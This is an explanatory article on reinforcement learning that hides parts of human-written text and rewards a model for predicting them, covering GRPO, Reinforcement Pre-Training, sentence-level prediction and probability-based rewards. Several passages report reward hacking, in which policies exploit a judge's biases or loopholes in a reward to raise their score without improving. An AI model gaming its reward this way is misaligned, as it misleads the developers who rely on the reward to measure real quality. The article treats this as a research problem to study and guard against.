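# Turning open-ended text into verifiable prediction targets for reinforcement learning

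## Checkable rewards, and why open-ended text lacks them

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes the correct attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and code. It does not apply directly to essays, stories or advice, because no program can mark them right or wrong. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to get around this limitation by hiding part of each human-written document and rewarding the model for predicting the hidden part.

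### What a language model computes

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. English tokens are mostly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. To generate text, the model picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

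The running example is the phrase "so long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token. Once "all" is in place, it might give "the" 0.77 and "our" 0.04. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities at each step, so "all the" gets 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, while "all our" gets about 0.018.

Products like these shrink quickly. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a total probability of roughly 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers therefore usually work with the logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum. With natural logarithms, "all the" comes to −0.82 − 0.26 = −1.08, and "all our" to −0.82 − 3.22 = −4.04. A log-probability closer to zero means the model predicted the text better.

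The total log-probability of a text becomes more negative as the text gets longer. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, corrects for length. The average is 0.54 for "all the" and 2.02 for "all our", which gives perplexities of 1.7 and 7.5. A perplexity of 7.5 means the model's average uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among seven or eight equally likely tokens. The 100-token passage has a perplexity of exactly 2, despite its tiny probability.

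Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token across huge amounts of web text, adjusting its weights to make the true token more probable. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and replied "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." That is a reasonable continuation, since lists of exercises look like that. To fix this, developers use supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same token-by-token training on instructions paired with good responses, so that the model learns to reproduce the responses.

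Reinforcement learning differs from both in that the model writes its own attempts instead of copying supplied text, and receives only a score for each. Researchers call the model the policy in this setting.

### Learning from a marked answer

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", usually shortened to RLVR. Its recipe replaces the learned model of quality used in earlier methods with a verification function. The policy receives a fixed reward if its answer is verifiably correct and nothing otherwise. A verifiable reward is therefore one computed by a fixed check against a known answer, without a learned judgement of quality.

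Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a grade-school problem whose answer a program can check without reading the working. Herman feeds the birds half a cup of food every morning and half a cup every afternoon through December, January and February. How many cups does he need? The policy first writes a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer, in which it adds 31 + 31 + 28 to get 90 days at one cup a day. It then gives its answer, 90. A program extracts that final number and compares it with the stored answer. For code, the equivalent is to run the policy's program on a set of test cases.

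A raw score says little by itself, because a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, deals with this by comparing the policy's attempts with one another. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which applied it on a large scale, a round of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to the same question, each with its own chain of thought and answer.
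2. A program checks every answer and assigns the rewards.
3. The training code subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more probable and the tokens of the rest less probable. A cap on the size of the change and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy keep the update small.

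If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. A correct response gets a large advantage when the policy usually fails the question. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. Every token in a response shares the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. The method relies on many samples to average this out.

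DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version trained without supervised fine-tuning, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, even though its reward depended only on the final answer and whether the response had the required format. The developers did not constrain the reasoning because human-written solutions often skip the checking and reconsidering that a model may need to learn.

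### No answer key for an essay

A program can check some properties of an essay. For example, Jurafsky and Martin reprint a prompt that asks for an essay on aluminium cans in food storage, with more than 30 sentences and the words "waste", "material" and "meal". A program can quickly confirm the length and the required words, but these checks would also pass 31 sentences of nonsense that included those words.

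Good responses to an open-ended prompt differ from one another in almost every word, and there is no stored answer for a program to compare them with. Such prompts are a substantial part of what people want from these systems. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI figures that put writing at roughly a quarter of ChatGPT use and about 40% of work-related messages.

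Reasoning skills learned on mathematics have mostly not carried over to open-ended requests. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models That Think, Chat Better*, found that open reasoning models trained mainly on mathematics did worse than ordinary instruction-tuned models on WildBench, a benchmark of varied user requests. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) separates the effect of the prompts from that of the reward. On AlpacaEval 2, which scores responses to general requests, models trained with a verifier reached 29.9 on mathematics prompts and 35.1 on questions drawn from the web. Replacing the verifier with a learned model of quality raised the web-question score to 47.8, and using conversational prompts instead of web questions raised it to 61.2. An AI model does the scoring on AlpacaEval 2, which probably favours training on a similar kind of reward. Even so, more checkable questions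 did not close the gap, as another model trained with the same verifier on 46 times as many web questions scored only 30.3.

Developers use substitutes for the missing check. The oldest is human preference, where people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people can supply, so developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which response people would prefer and gives the prediction as a score. Language models now often supply the preferences instead of people. For the helpfulness reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, another language model compared the two responses in each pair four times, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs in which the preference was clear.

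A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the response and grades it, so no separate reward model is needed. To make the grading less vague, developers can give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria for that prompt. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which each criterion has a weight, the judge answers yes or no to each, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns. For example, a rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for naming a drug interaction, 3 for advising a visit to a doctor, and −2 for inventing a dosage. A response that names the interaction but doesn't advise a visit earns 5 points, plus 2 for not inventing a dosage, so it scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7.

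All these substitutes are open to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes how learned reward models stop tracking quality once a policy has been optimized against them for too long. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that exploit a judge's hidden biases. To limit this risk, the DeepSeek developers used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage of reinforcement learning.

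Optimising a model's writing without a reliable check tends to produce fluent but low-quality text, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026).

### The answer already in the text

An intermediate approach keeps a stored answer but trains a model to decide whether the policy's answer means the same thing. This extends verification from numbers to phrases, but has not extended it much further. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) notes that such experiments used answers of about ten words. Two essays on the same subject are not equivalent or contradictory in the way two short answers can be.

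The methods covered here start from the observation that an existing document already contains the answer to one kind of question, namely what comes next or what somebody has removed. The mathematician Claude Shannon used this idea around 1950 to measure how much information English carries. He had people guess a text letter by letter and corrected them whenever they were wrong. The text served as the answer key, so nobody had to write one. Pretraining is the same game at a vast scale, and Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned it into reinforcement learning by having the policy reason before each guess.

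Take a short paragraph:

> The bakery on Mill Street gets all its salt from a salt pan on the coast that belongs to the owner's cousin. Last March a storm closed the coast road, and for three days the shop sold only coffee.

The simplest target is the next token. If we cut the paragraph off after "nothing but", the held-out text, which is hidden from the policy, is "coffee". The policy can reason that no road means no salt and no salt means no bread, so the missing word is something a bakery can sell without baking. A match reward is 1 if the prediction agrees with the held-out text and 0 otherwise, so "tea" gets 0 even though it is a sensible answer.

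A reference-answer target pairs a question with a stored answer. For example, the question might be why a bakery sold no bread for three days, and the stored answer might be "A storm closed the road to the coast, and the bakery only uses salt from there." Forum threads and exam papers already contain questions, but for plain documents a person or another model has to write them. The policy will almost never reproduce the stored wording, so exact matching is useless. Researchers instead measure how probable the stored answer is given the policy's chain of thought, or how closely the policy's response resembles it.

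A masked-passage target is made by removing the middle sentence and leaving the other two. The policy has to infer what could connect a fussy choice of salt with a shop that has only coffee to sell. Jurafsky and Martin describe how older models of the BERT family learned by filling in single hidden words from the words on both sides. Masked-passage prediction extends this to a sentence or more. The score can again be a probability. Alternatively, the policy can choose the true sentence from a list that includes distractors, which are plausible wrong options such as "Last March the owner bought a new coffee machine." Its answer is then a single letter, which a program can check as easily as Herman's 90 cups.

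The hidden part can also be much larger, up to a whole chapter of a novel.

### The argument in four premises

The case for training on such targets needs four things to be true.

Text supplies a checkable target because an author wrote the held-out words before the policy tried to predict them. A rule or a probability calculation can compare the two, so nobody has to judge the quality of the attempt. Dong and colleagues present this as a solution to the shortage of question sets with verified answers. Those sets cover few subjects, while ordinary text is plentiful and covers nearly everything people write about.

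*Reasoning helps to predict the target.* It does in the bakery paragraph, but it may not in a sentence whose next word is "of". This premise matters for GRPO because if good and bad chains of thought led to equally good predictions, the attempts in a group would differ only by luck, and training would have nothing useful to reinforce. Dong and colleagues add that reasoning lets a model spend more computation on each prediction than a single pass through the network allows.

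This approach assumes that *the reward rises only when prediction improves*. A judge may favor long answers or a confident tone. Comparing the output with fixed words avoids those biases, and Dong and colleagues say that a rule-based reward of this kind "inherently minimizes the risk of reward hacking". The assumption has to hold throughout sustained training, in which the policy makes a huge number of attempts and training reinforces any other way of raising the reward along with better prediction.

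Training a model to predict missing sentences rests on the hope that this practice will improve the essays and explanations people usually want from it. Pretraining offers a precedent. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model can learn from word prediction alone that dahlias are flowers, that the square root of 4 is 2 and that Virginia Woolf wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Predicting harder stretches of text, with time to reason, may similarly teach a model how an argument develops or why a character acts. The reward cannot show whether prediction practice improves responses, because it scores only predictions of existing text, not answers to new requests.

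## Predicting the next token or the next passage

The smallest target is a single token. In Reinforcement Pre-Training (Dong et al., June 2025), the policy reasons at length and then predicts one token of an existing text. In later methods it predicts a whole sentence, which is closer to what people want from a model but harder to check.

### How Reinforcement Pre-Training works

The training code cuts a document at some position and shows the policy the text before the cut, called the prefix. The prompt asks the policy to reason step by step, then put the most probable next token in a box. The policy makes eight attempts at each prefix. A program compares each boxed prediction with the held-out text, and GRPO reinforces the successful attempts, as it would for a mathematics problem.

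The program compares bytes, the units in which a computer stores text. An ordinary English letter, space or punctuation mark takes up one byte. A prediction earns a reward of 1 if it meets two conditions, and 0 otherwise:

1. Its bytes are identical to the opening bytes of the held-out text.
2. It ends at a point where a token of the held-out text ends.

Comparing bytes lets the program mark a prediction that runs over several tokens, or one that the tokenizer would split up differently.

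Suppose we cut the paragraph about the bakery after "for three days the shop sold". The held-out text is " only coffee." and a typical tokenizer would split it into " only", " coffee" and the full stop, with each space belonging to the word after it. Those tokens take up 5, 7 and 1 bytes, so a correct prediction has to end after 5, 12 or 13 bytes. Eight attempts might go like this:

| Prediction | Bytes | Matches the opening bytes? | Ends at a token boundary? | Reward |
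|---|---|---|---|---|
| " only" (two attempts) | 5 | yes | yes | 1 |
| " only coffee" | 12 | yes | yes | 1 |
| " on" | 3 | yes | no | 0 |
| "only", without the space | 4 | no | no | 0 |
| " nothing" | 8 | no | no | 0 |
| " bread" | 6 | no | no | 0 |
| " no" | 3 | no | no | 0 |

Three of the eight attempts succeed, so the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each successful attempt gets an advantage of +1.29 and each failed one gets −0.77.

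Without the boundary condition, the policy could earn a reward by predicting a single space, since a space comes before most English words. A longer prediction earns no more reward and is more likely to be wrong, so the reward gives no incentive to predict more than one token. Dong and colleagues also tried checking only the first token, and giving partial credit for wrong guesses to which the model assigned high probability. These variants worked about equally well.

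Many tokens are too easy to be worth reasoning about. After "once upon a", any language model will predict "time". To exclude such tokens, the researchers ran a small model with 1.5 billion parameters over the text and calculated the entropy of its 16 most likely next tokens at each position. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability, from zero when one token gets all of it to a maximum when all the tokens are equally likely. They trained only on positions where entropy was above a threshold.

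This filter finds tokens that are hard to predict, but tokens can be hard for different reasons. The next number in a calculation may be hard because the model has to work it out. The name of a new character in a story is hard because the author could have picked almost any name. Entropy is high in both cases, but reasoning helps only with the calculation.

### What the training improved

Dong and colleagues started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating the output of DeepSeek-R1, although the method's name suggests pretraining from scratch. They trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions, rather than on general web text. Training ran for 1,000 steps, each with 256 prefixes.

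The researchers then measured how often the model predicted the right token in 200 problems kept out of training. They sorted positions by entropy into easy, medium and hard.

| Model and method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, picking its most probable token directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

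Asking the original model to reason first made it far worse, probably in large part because the task was unfamiliar. A model that has learned to solve mathematics problems may start solving the problem instead of guessing the next word of someone else's solution. The original model's first-attempt accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 3% to 6% across seven versions. Most of the rise from 1.4% to 23.8% only recovered what the model could already do without reasoning. The net gain on hard tokens was 3.3 points over direct prediction, and it required a long chain of thought for each token.

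Accuracy kept improving as training went on. The researchers measured it at six points between 100 and 1,200 steps, and a smooth curve fitted the results closely at all three levels of difficulty.

The trained model also did better on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Its score rose from 36.1% to 39.0% on SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The original model was also allowed to reason before answering, so these gains of two to three points are the fair estimate of the benefit. Dong and colleagues also claim leads of 7 and about 22 points over a 32-billion-parameter model, but the scores they list give leads of 1.8 and 14.6 points, and the larger model had to answer without reasoning.

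Another experiment tested whether the method prepares a model for ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The researchers trained on 256 questions with checkable answers and tested on 200 others. The original model's score rose from 51.2% to 52.7%, while the score of the model with Reinforcement Pre-Training rose from 56.3% to 58.3%. The gap between them grew only slightly, from 5.1 to 5.6 points. A third model, given ordinary next-token training on the same mathematical text, scored only 10.7% before reinforcement learning. Published solutions are terse, so copying them token by token may have damaged the model's habit of reasoning at length. Reinforcement learning avoided this damage because the policy wrote its own reasoning.

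These results provide little evidence about open-ended text. In a worked solution, the next token often follows from a calculation, so a model can find it by reasoning, but the author of an essay has much more freedom in choosing it. The benchmark gains were also uneven. On MMLU-Pro, the score for mathematics rose from 86.0% to 91.5%, but history gained only 1.5 points and economics lost 3. The score for literature and arts on SuperGPQA fell from 29.5% to 29.0%. None of the tests involved writing for a reader, and Dong and colleagues list general text as future work.

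### Why a match reward favours the most likely token

When authors are free to continue in different ways, a match reward pushes the policy towards the most common choice. Imagine that many authors had written the same prefix, and let q(v) be the share of them who would continue with token v. The policy sees only the prefix, so it cannot know which of these authors wrote the document. After its reasoning, it names token v with some probability π(v). Its expected reward is the chance that its choice agrees with the author's:

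expected reward = Σ q(v) π(v)

The sum runs over all tokens. Because the π(v) add up to 1, it is a weighted average of the q(v) and cannot exceed the largest q(v). The policy reaches this maximum by giving all its probability to the most likely token, the one with the largest q(v).

Suppose that after "the shop sold", 50% of authors would write "only", 30% would write "nothing" and 20% would write "no". A policy that always answers "only" earns an average reward of 0.5. A policy that samples the three words at the same rates as authors earns 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The second policy is a more accurate model of how people write, but it gets a lower reward.

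Ordinary pretraining favours the second policy. It scores a model by the log-probability of the true token, so the expected score is Σ q(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the model's probability for v. This sum is highest when p(v) equals q(v) for every token. In the example, the faithful probabilities score −1.03. A model that gives 98% to "only" and 1% to each of the others scores −2.31, because its score is very low whenever an author chooses another word.

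The two kinds of training also differ in how strongly they respond when the model thought the true token was unlikely. The match reward trains the model to increase p, the probability of the true token, while pretraining trains it to increase log p, which has a gradient 1/p times as large. Pretraining's gradient is therefore 100 times as large when p is 0.01, but only twice as large when p is 0.5. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) builds on this connection by treating ordinary pretraining as a form of reinforcement learning, with a reward already contained in its loss.

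The derivation applies to the average reward, which Dong and colleagues set out to maximise. GRPO also divides by each group's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to rare successes, so a trained policy may not name the same token every time. Even so, the policy earns no reward for knowing that "nothing" was a reasonable second choice.

A next-token reward favors the most likely continuation. This hardly matters when nearly all authors would continue in the same way, as they would after "2 + 2 =", but in a story it rewards the policy for guessing the most conventional word at every position. The reward applies to the boxed prediction, and nobody can tell from prediction accuracy whether it would also make the model's own stories more conventional.

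### When several continuations are valid

In *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the whole approach. They argue that a mathematics problem has a definite answer, whereas continuations are "inherently open-ended with multiple valid possibilities". A document records only one of these possibilities. They therefore call the match with that continuation a "pseudo-reward" and consider it too simple to check whether the reasoning was sound.

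In the bakery example, " nothing" was a good prediction, because the author could easily have written "the shop sold nothing but coffee". " bread" was a bad one, because the shop had no salt to bake with. Both got a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.77, so the update discouraged the good reasoning behind " nothing" as much as the bad reasoning behind " bread".

Over many documents, the average reward can still separate likely continuations from unlikely ones. If 30% of writers would put "nothing" in such a place and almost none would put "bread", reasoning that leads to "nothing" will succeed much more often. Each attempt's reward is noisy, so training needs more attempts to average out the noise. But more data cannot remove the preference for the most common choice, because that choice earns the highest average reward.

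The complaint about unsound reasoning also applies to mathematics, where a policy can reach the right number by a faulty argument. But a lucky guess is less likely when the answer is a three-digit number than when it is the word "only".

Tan and colleagues propose a rival method called PreRL. Its rewards come from 7,500 mathematics problems with known answers, so it avoids the objection by giving up on open-ended text. Anyone training on ordinary documents still has to decide which differences from the original should not lower the reward.

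### Predicting a sentence and checking its meaning

Comparing bytes counts every change of wording as an error, so it doesn't work for whole sentences. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), from Tencent, uses sentences as targets and has another language model compare them with the predictions.

Their training alternates between two tasks. In next-segment prediction, the policy sees the beginning of a document and predicts the next sentence. In middle-segment prediction, it also sees the sentence after the missing one. This extra sentence can rule out many otherwise reasonable continuations, so the task should have fewer valid answers. In both tasks, the policy reasons before predicting and makes eight attempts at each target.

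A generative reward model then scores each attempt. This language model compares the prediction with the original text and generates a 1 if they have the same meaning or a 0 if they do not. It is instructed to ignore differences in wording.

Li and colleagues first required the prediction to have exactly the same content as the missing sentence. This rule was too strict because sentences carry different amounts of information. One sentence of a solution may contain a single formula, and the next may complete half the proof. The policy often predicted the contents of several sentences at once and got no reward. The researchers therefore gave the reward model several sentences of the original and had it check whether the prediction matched the beginning of that passage. With this looser rule, the policy wrote longer responses and did better on mathematics tests.

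It is debatable whether this reward is still verifiable. The original sentence is a known answer, and the reward model scores only whether the prediction matches its meaning, so a well-written prediction with the wrong content should score 0. However, a neural network compares the meanings, and it can make mistakes that a byte comparison cannot.

How serious this is depends on the sentence. In one example from the paper, the policy predicts the last line of a calculation, which gives a Fourier transform as 2 sin(aξ)/ξ. Another model can compare that formula with the original quite reliably. Suppose instead that the missing sentence is the one about the storm and the coffee, and the policy predicts "One winter, bad weather cut off the supplies and the shop had no bread to sell." The events are roughly the same, but the month is wrong and the coffee is missing, so competent readers could disagree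 about the score. They could also disagree about "Then, last year, something went wrong", which arguably matches the start of the passage but contains almost no detail. Training will reinforce such a prediction whenever the reward model accepts it.

The reward is therefore close to verifiable for technical text and depends more on judgement as the text becomes more open-ended. Even then, it has an advantage over grading an essay without a reference, because the reward model has the narrower task of comparing a prediction with the original text.

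The training text included Wikipedia, scientific papers and online conversations, so it was much broader than competition problems. The researchers started with base models, which had only been pretrained, and used some supervised fine-tuning to teach them to follow the instructions. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's scores before and after the reinforcement learning.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After next-segment and middle-segment training |
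|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 31.3 | 39.4 |
| KOR-Bench (reasoning with unfamiliar rules) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 20.6 | 27.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 | 27.2 |

After ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the same starting model scored 27.6 and 27.7 on the two AIME tests, slightly higher than after training to predict sentences. Training with both methods, one after the other, brought the scores to 29.9 and 29.0.

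Some of these gains may have other causes. The training data also contained selected mathematics questions with answers, so the AIME gains cannot all be attributed to ordinary text. The benefit varied between models. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters went from 16.7 to 28.3 on GPQA-Diamond but did not improve on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the model's starting score was below the 25 expected from random guessing. The model probably learned to give its answers in a usable form, and may not have learned much science.

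In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Li and colleagues reported improvements of 4.6% from using the method to continue pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model, and 3.4% from using it as preparation for further training. All the tests in the 2025 version have definite answers, as do those in Reinforcement Pre-Training. They support the claim that predicting sentences improves reasoning, but do not show whether it improves writing.

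### Similarity scores and chosen gaps

Comparing a model's internal states is another way to avoid penalising differences in wording. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, point out that ordinary training penalises "automobiles move quickly" when the original text is "cars are fast". Their policy predicts a few tokens without first writing a chain of thought. The reward measures the similarity between the model's internal representations of each predicted token and the true one.

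They tested this on two small models that compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. On 12 tasks with long documents, one model averaged 13.5 after ordinary next-token training, 16.9 after next-sequence prediction with the similarity reward, and 16.6 when only exact matches were rewarded. The other model scored 15.7 with next-token training, 17.0 with the similarity reward and 16.5 with exact matches. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising continuations at difficult positions, and the similarity reward added less than a point. The benefit peaked with continuations of five tokens and declined at seven. Hwang and colleagues suspect that the similarity score becomes less discriminating over longer stretches, which would make it a poor fit for whole paragraphs.

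*PretrainZero* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact match but tries to choose better spans to hide. One model learns both to select a span of text to hide and to recover a hidden span by reasoning about the surrounding text. Training rewards the model for selecting spans that it currently fails to recover and for recovering those same spans. These goals conflict, so the spans should get harder as the model improves. Ideally the model will choose spans that it can work out with effort, such as the result of a battle that the article goes on to describe. Rewarding only failure would lead it to hide arbitrary details, such as catalogue numbers.

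Xing and colleagues used Wikipedia as their text and started from base models, with no supervised fine-tuning. They report that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 8.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 6.0 on SuperGPQA and 10.6 on a collection of mathematics tests. These gains matter because Reinforcement Pre-Training had left open the possibility that the method only worked on mathematical text. But an encyclopedia is still a favourable case, since its sentences mostly state facts and there are few correct ways to fill in a hidden fact.

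### A long chain of thought for one token of feedback

All the methods that reason before predicting use a lot of compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the general argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where he compares how much information a model can learn per token it processes or writes.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Much of the next token is predictable from the context, so Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then receive only a signal of whether its answer was right. That signal carries at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per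 token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining.

The same calculation gives a similar result for next-token reasoning. A right-or-wrong mark provides a full bit of information only if the policy succeeds half the time. It provides about 0.8 bits at a success rate of 23.8%, the trained model's accuracy on hard tokens, and about 0.1 bits at 1.4%, the model's starting accuracy. Dong and colleagues allowed up to 8,192 tokens for each response. If we assume a typical length of 1,000, the trained model gets about 0.0008 bits per token it writes, nearly 4,000 times less than Ord's figure for pretraining.

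Reinforcement learning compares especially poorly with pretraining here because both methods learn from the same text. Pretraining uses the true token as the target, whereas a match reward depends only on whether the policy's guess was right. If all eight guesses are wrong, the policy learns nothing from that prefix under GRPO. The main run of Reinforcement Pre-Training used 256,000 prefixes and therefore about two million chains of thought, eight for each prefix. Ordinary pretraining would make one prediction for each of 256,000 tokens, which is roughly the length of two novels.

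Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and that a model may absorb less than the limit in either kind of training. He also notes that information varies in value. Learning whether you have succeeded at a task is nearly always useful, whereas much of what pretraining teaches is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. This second caveat strengthens the case for reinforcement learning on mathematics problems more than the case for next-token reasoning. A policy that reasons for 1,000 tokens to guess the next word of a hasty comment uses the heavy computation of reinforcement learning to gain the kind of information that Ord considers least valuable. The choice of positions is therefore crucial, which is why most of these methods try to select difficult ones.

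The argument for accepting this drawback is that reinforcement learning may teach something that pretraining does not, and that text could supply it with an almost unlimited number of exercises. Jack Morris made this argument in the essay *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs* (2025), a month after Reinforcement Pre-Training appeared. The title refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train the largest models of the time. Reinforcement learning was then using far less data than pretraining, and typical runs lasted a few thousand steps at most. Developers were trying to expand it by building more sets of problems, each with its own checking program. Morris considered that slow and messy, and proposed using text from the web instead.

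Morris bases the argument on the claim that "Next-token prediction is verifiable", and considers checking the next tokens of a web page essentially the same as checking the answer to a mathematics problem. Mathematics and code are special only because they are easy to check, so a model should be able to learn to reason from any kind of text. This requires reinforcement learning because most web pages have no written examples of the right reasoning.

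Ord's analysis offers some support for this proposal as well as identifying a drawback. Ord suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise, but without the breadth that came from predicting text on every subject. Reinforcement learning on text from the whole web would be a natural way to regain that breadth.

Morris nevertheless called Reinforcement Pre-Training "a classic case of academic titlegrabbing" because the researchers had fine-tuned one model on one mathematics dataset. Morris wrongly described the training data as multiple-choice questions, which Dong and colleagues used only for testing, but the complaint about the narrow data is fair. Morris did not conclude from the narrow experiment that general text would fail, and argued that an idea that makes sense from first principles deserves more work. The later results from Wikipedia and mixed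 web text give that view some support, although those experiments used targets longer than a single token.

Morris leaves the choice of reward open, but notes that some tokens on the web are trivially easy to guess and others are impossible with any amount of reasoning, and suggests giving the policy more credit when it is confident and right. A graded reward would also address part of Ord's objection, because a score with many possible values can carry more than one bit. *RLP* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses a graded reward, scoring a chain of thought by how much it raises the log-probability of the true token.

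## Scoring a chain of thought by the probability it gives to the reference text

A match reward gives zero both to a chain of thought that nearly led to the right answer and to one that made no progress toward it. Because the policy is a language model, the training code can compute a finer score by putting the reference answer after the chain of thought and measuring the probability the model assigns to it. Researchers have developed this idea mostly on questions with short reference answers, and they disagree about how to turn the probability into a reward.

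### Reading off the probability of a known answer

Suppose the policy reads the paragraph about the bakery and has to say why the shop had no bread. The reference answer is "no salt". The policy writes two chains of thought, or thoughts for short:

- Thought A: "The coast road was closed, and all the shop's salt comes from the coast."
- Thought B: "A shop with only coffee to sell probably has a broken oven."

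For a match reward, the policy would now write an answer after each thought, and a program would compare it with "no salt". For a probability-based reward, the training code writes "no salt" after each thought itself and runs the result through the model. A single pass gives the probability of every token in the answer, and so of the whole answer. The numbers might look like this:

| | "no" | "salt" | Whole answer |
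|---|---|---|---|
| No thought | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| After thought A | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| After thought B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Thought A makes the right answer three times as likely as it was without any thought, while thought B halves its chances.

Splicing in the reference answer can produce tokens that the policy would not have generated there, because a tokenizer may merge the last character of the tag that opens the answer with whatever comes next. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, avoid this by ending the thought just before the tag's closing bracket. When they split the text at the full tag instead, training became unstable.

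### The same average as a match reward, with less luck

The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, VeriFree, uses the probability itself as the reward. For a question x, a thought z and a reference answer y*, the reward is

R = π(y* | x, z)

where π stands for the policy's probabilities. Thought A earns 0.6 and thought B earns 0.1.

The probability reward equals the average match reward. If the policy answered many times after thought A, about 60% of its answers would be "no salt" and earn 1, and the others would earn 0, so the average would approach 0.6. The probability reward gives that average without sampling any answers.

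Sampling an answer makes the match reward much noisier. If the policy writes one answer after each thought, there is a 42% chance that both answers are right or both are wrong, so the two thoughts get the same match reward. There is also a 4% chance that only the answer after thought B is right, so training reinforces the worse thought. The probability reward is always higher for A than for B. If the policy writes each thought half the time, the match reward has a variance of 0.23 and the probability reward has a variance of 0.06. The extra variance comes from sampling the answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the whole training update is never higher with the probability reward than with the match reward.

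The equality holds only if a single string counts as correct. Suppose the policy also answers "it ran out of salt" 30% of the time after thought A. A competent reader would accept 90% of its answers, but the probability reward is still 0.6. Zhou and colleagues tested how much this matters by collecting equivalent correct answers to mathematics problems and giving credit for all of them. The scores rose only slightly. However, short mathematical answers have few equivalent forms, so the experiment gives little evidence about answers a sentence long.

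### Averaging the tokens instead of multiplying them

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one improbable token can make it very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, although that token is still unlikely. The token may only be a synonym for the word the model would have used.

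They therefore use the average probability of the tokens. In their example, the average barely moves, from 0.54 to 0.55. They also subtract the average that the same answer gets without a thought, and clip the result so that it stays between 0 and 1:

R = clip(average after the thought − average without a thought)

In the bakery example, the averages are 0.775 after thought A, 0.35 after thought B and 0.45 without a thought. Subtracting the no-thought average gives a score of 0.325 for thought A and −0.10 for thought B, which clipping raises to 0.

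In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, before this training. Training with the average raised the score to 55.4, while training with the likelihood of the whole sequence lowered it to 33.5. VeriFree avoids this problem by using only questions whose answers have fewer than seven tokens.

However, the average no longer equals the probability of a correct answer. If the policy gave "no" a probability of 1 and "salt" a probability of 0, the average would be 0.5, even though the policy could never produce that answer. This leniency is useful when the policy would use a synonym for the missing token, but less useful when that token is essential to the answer.

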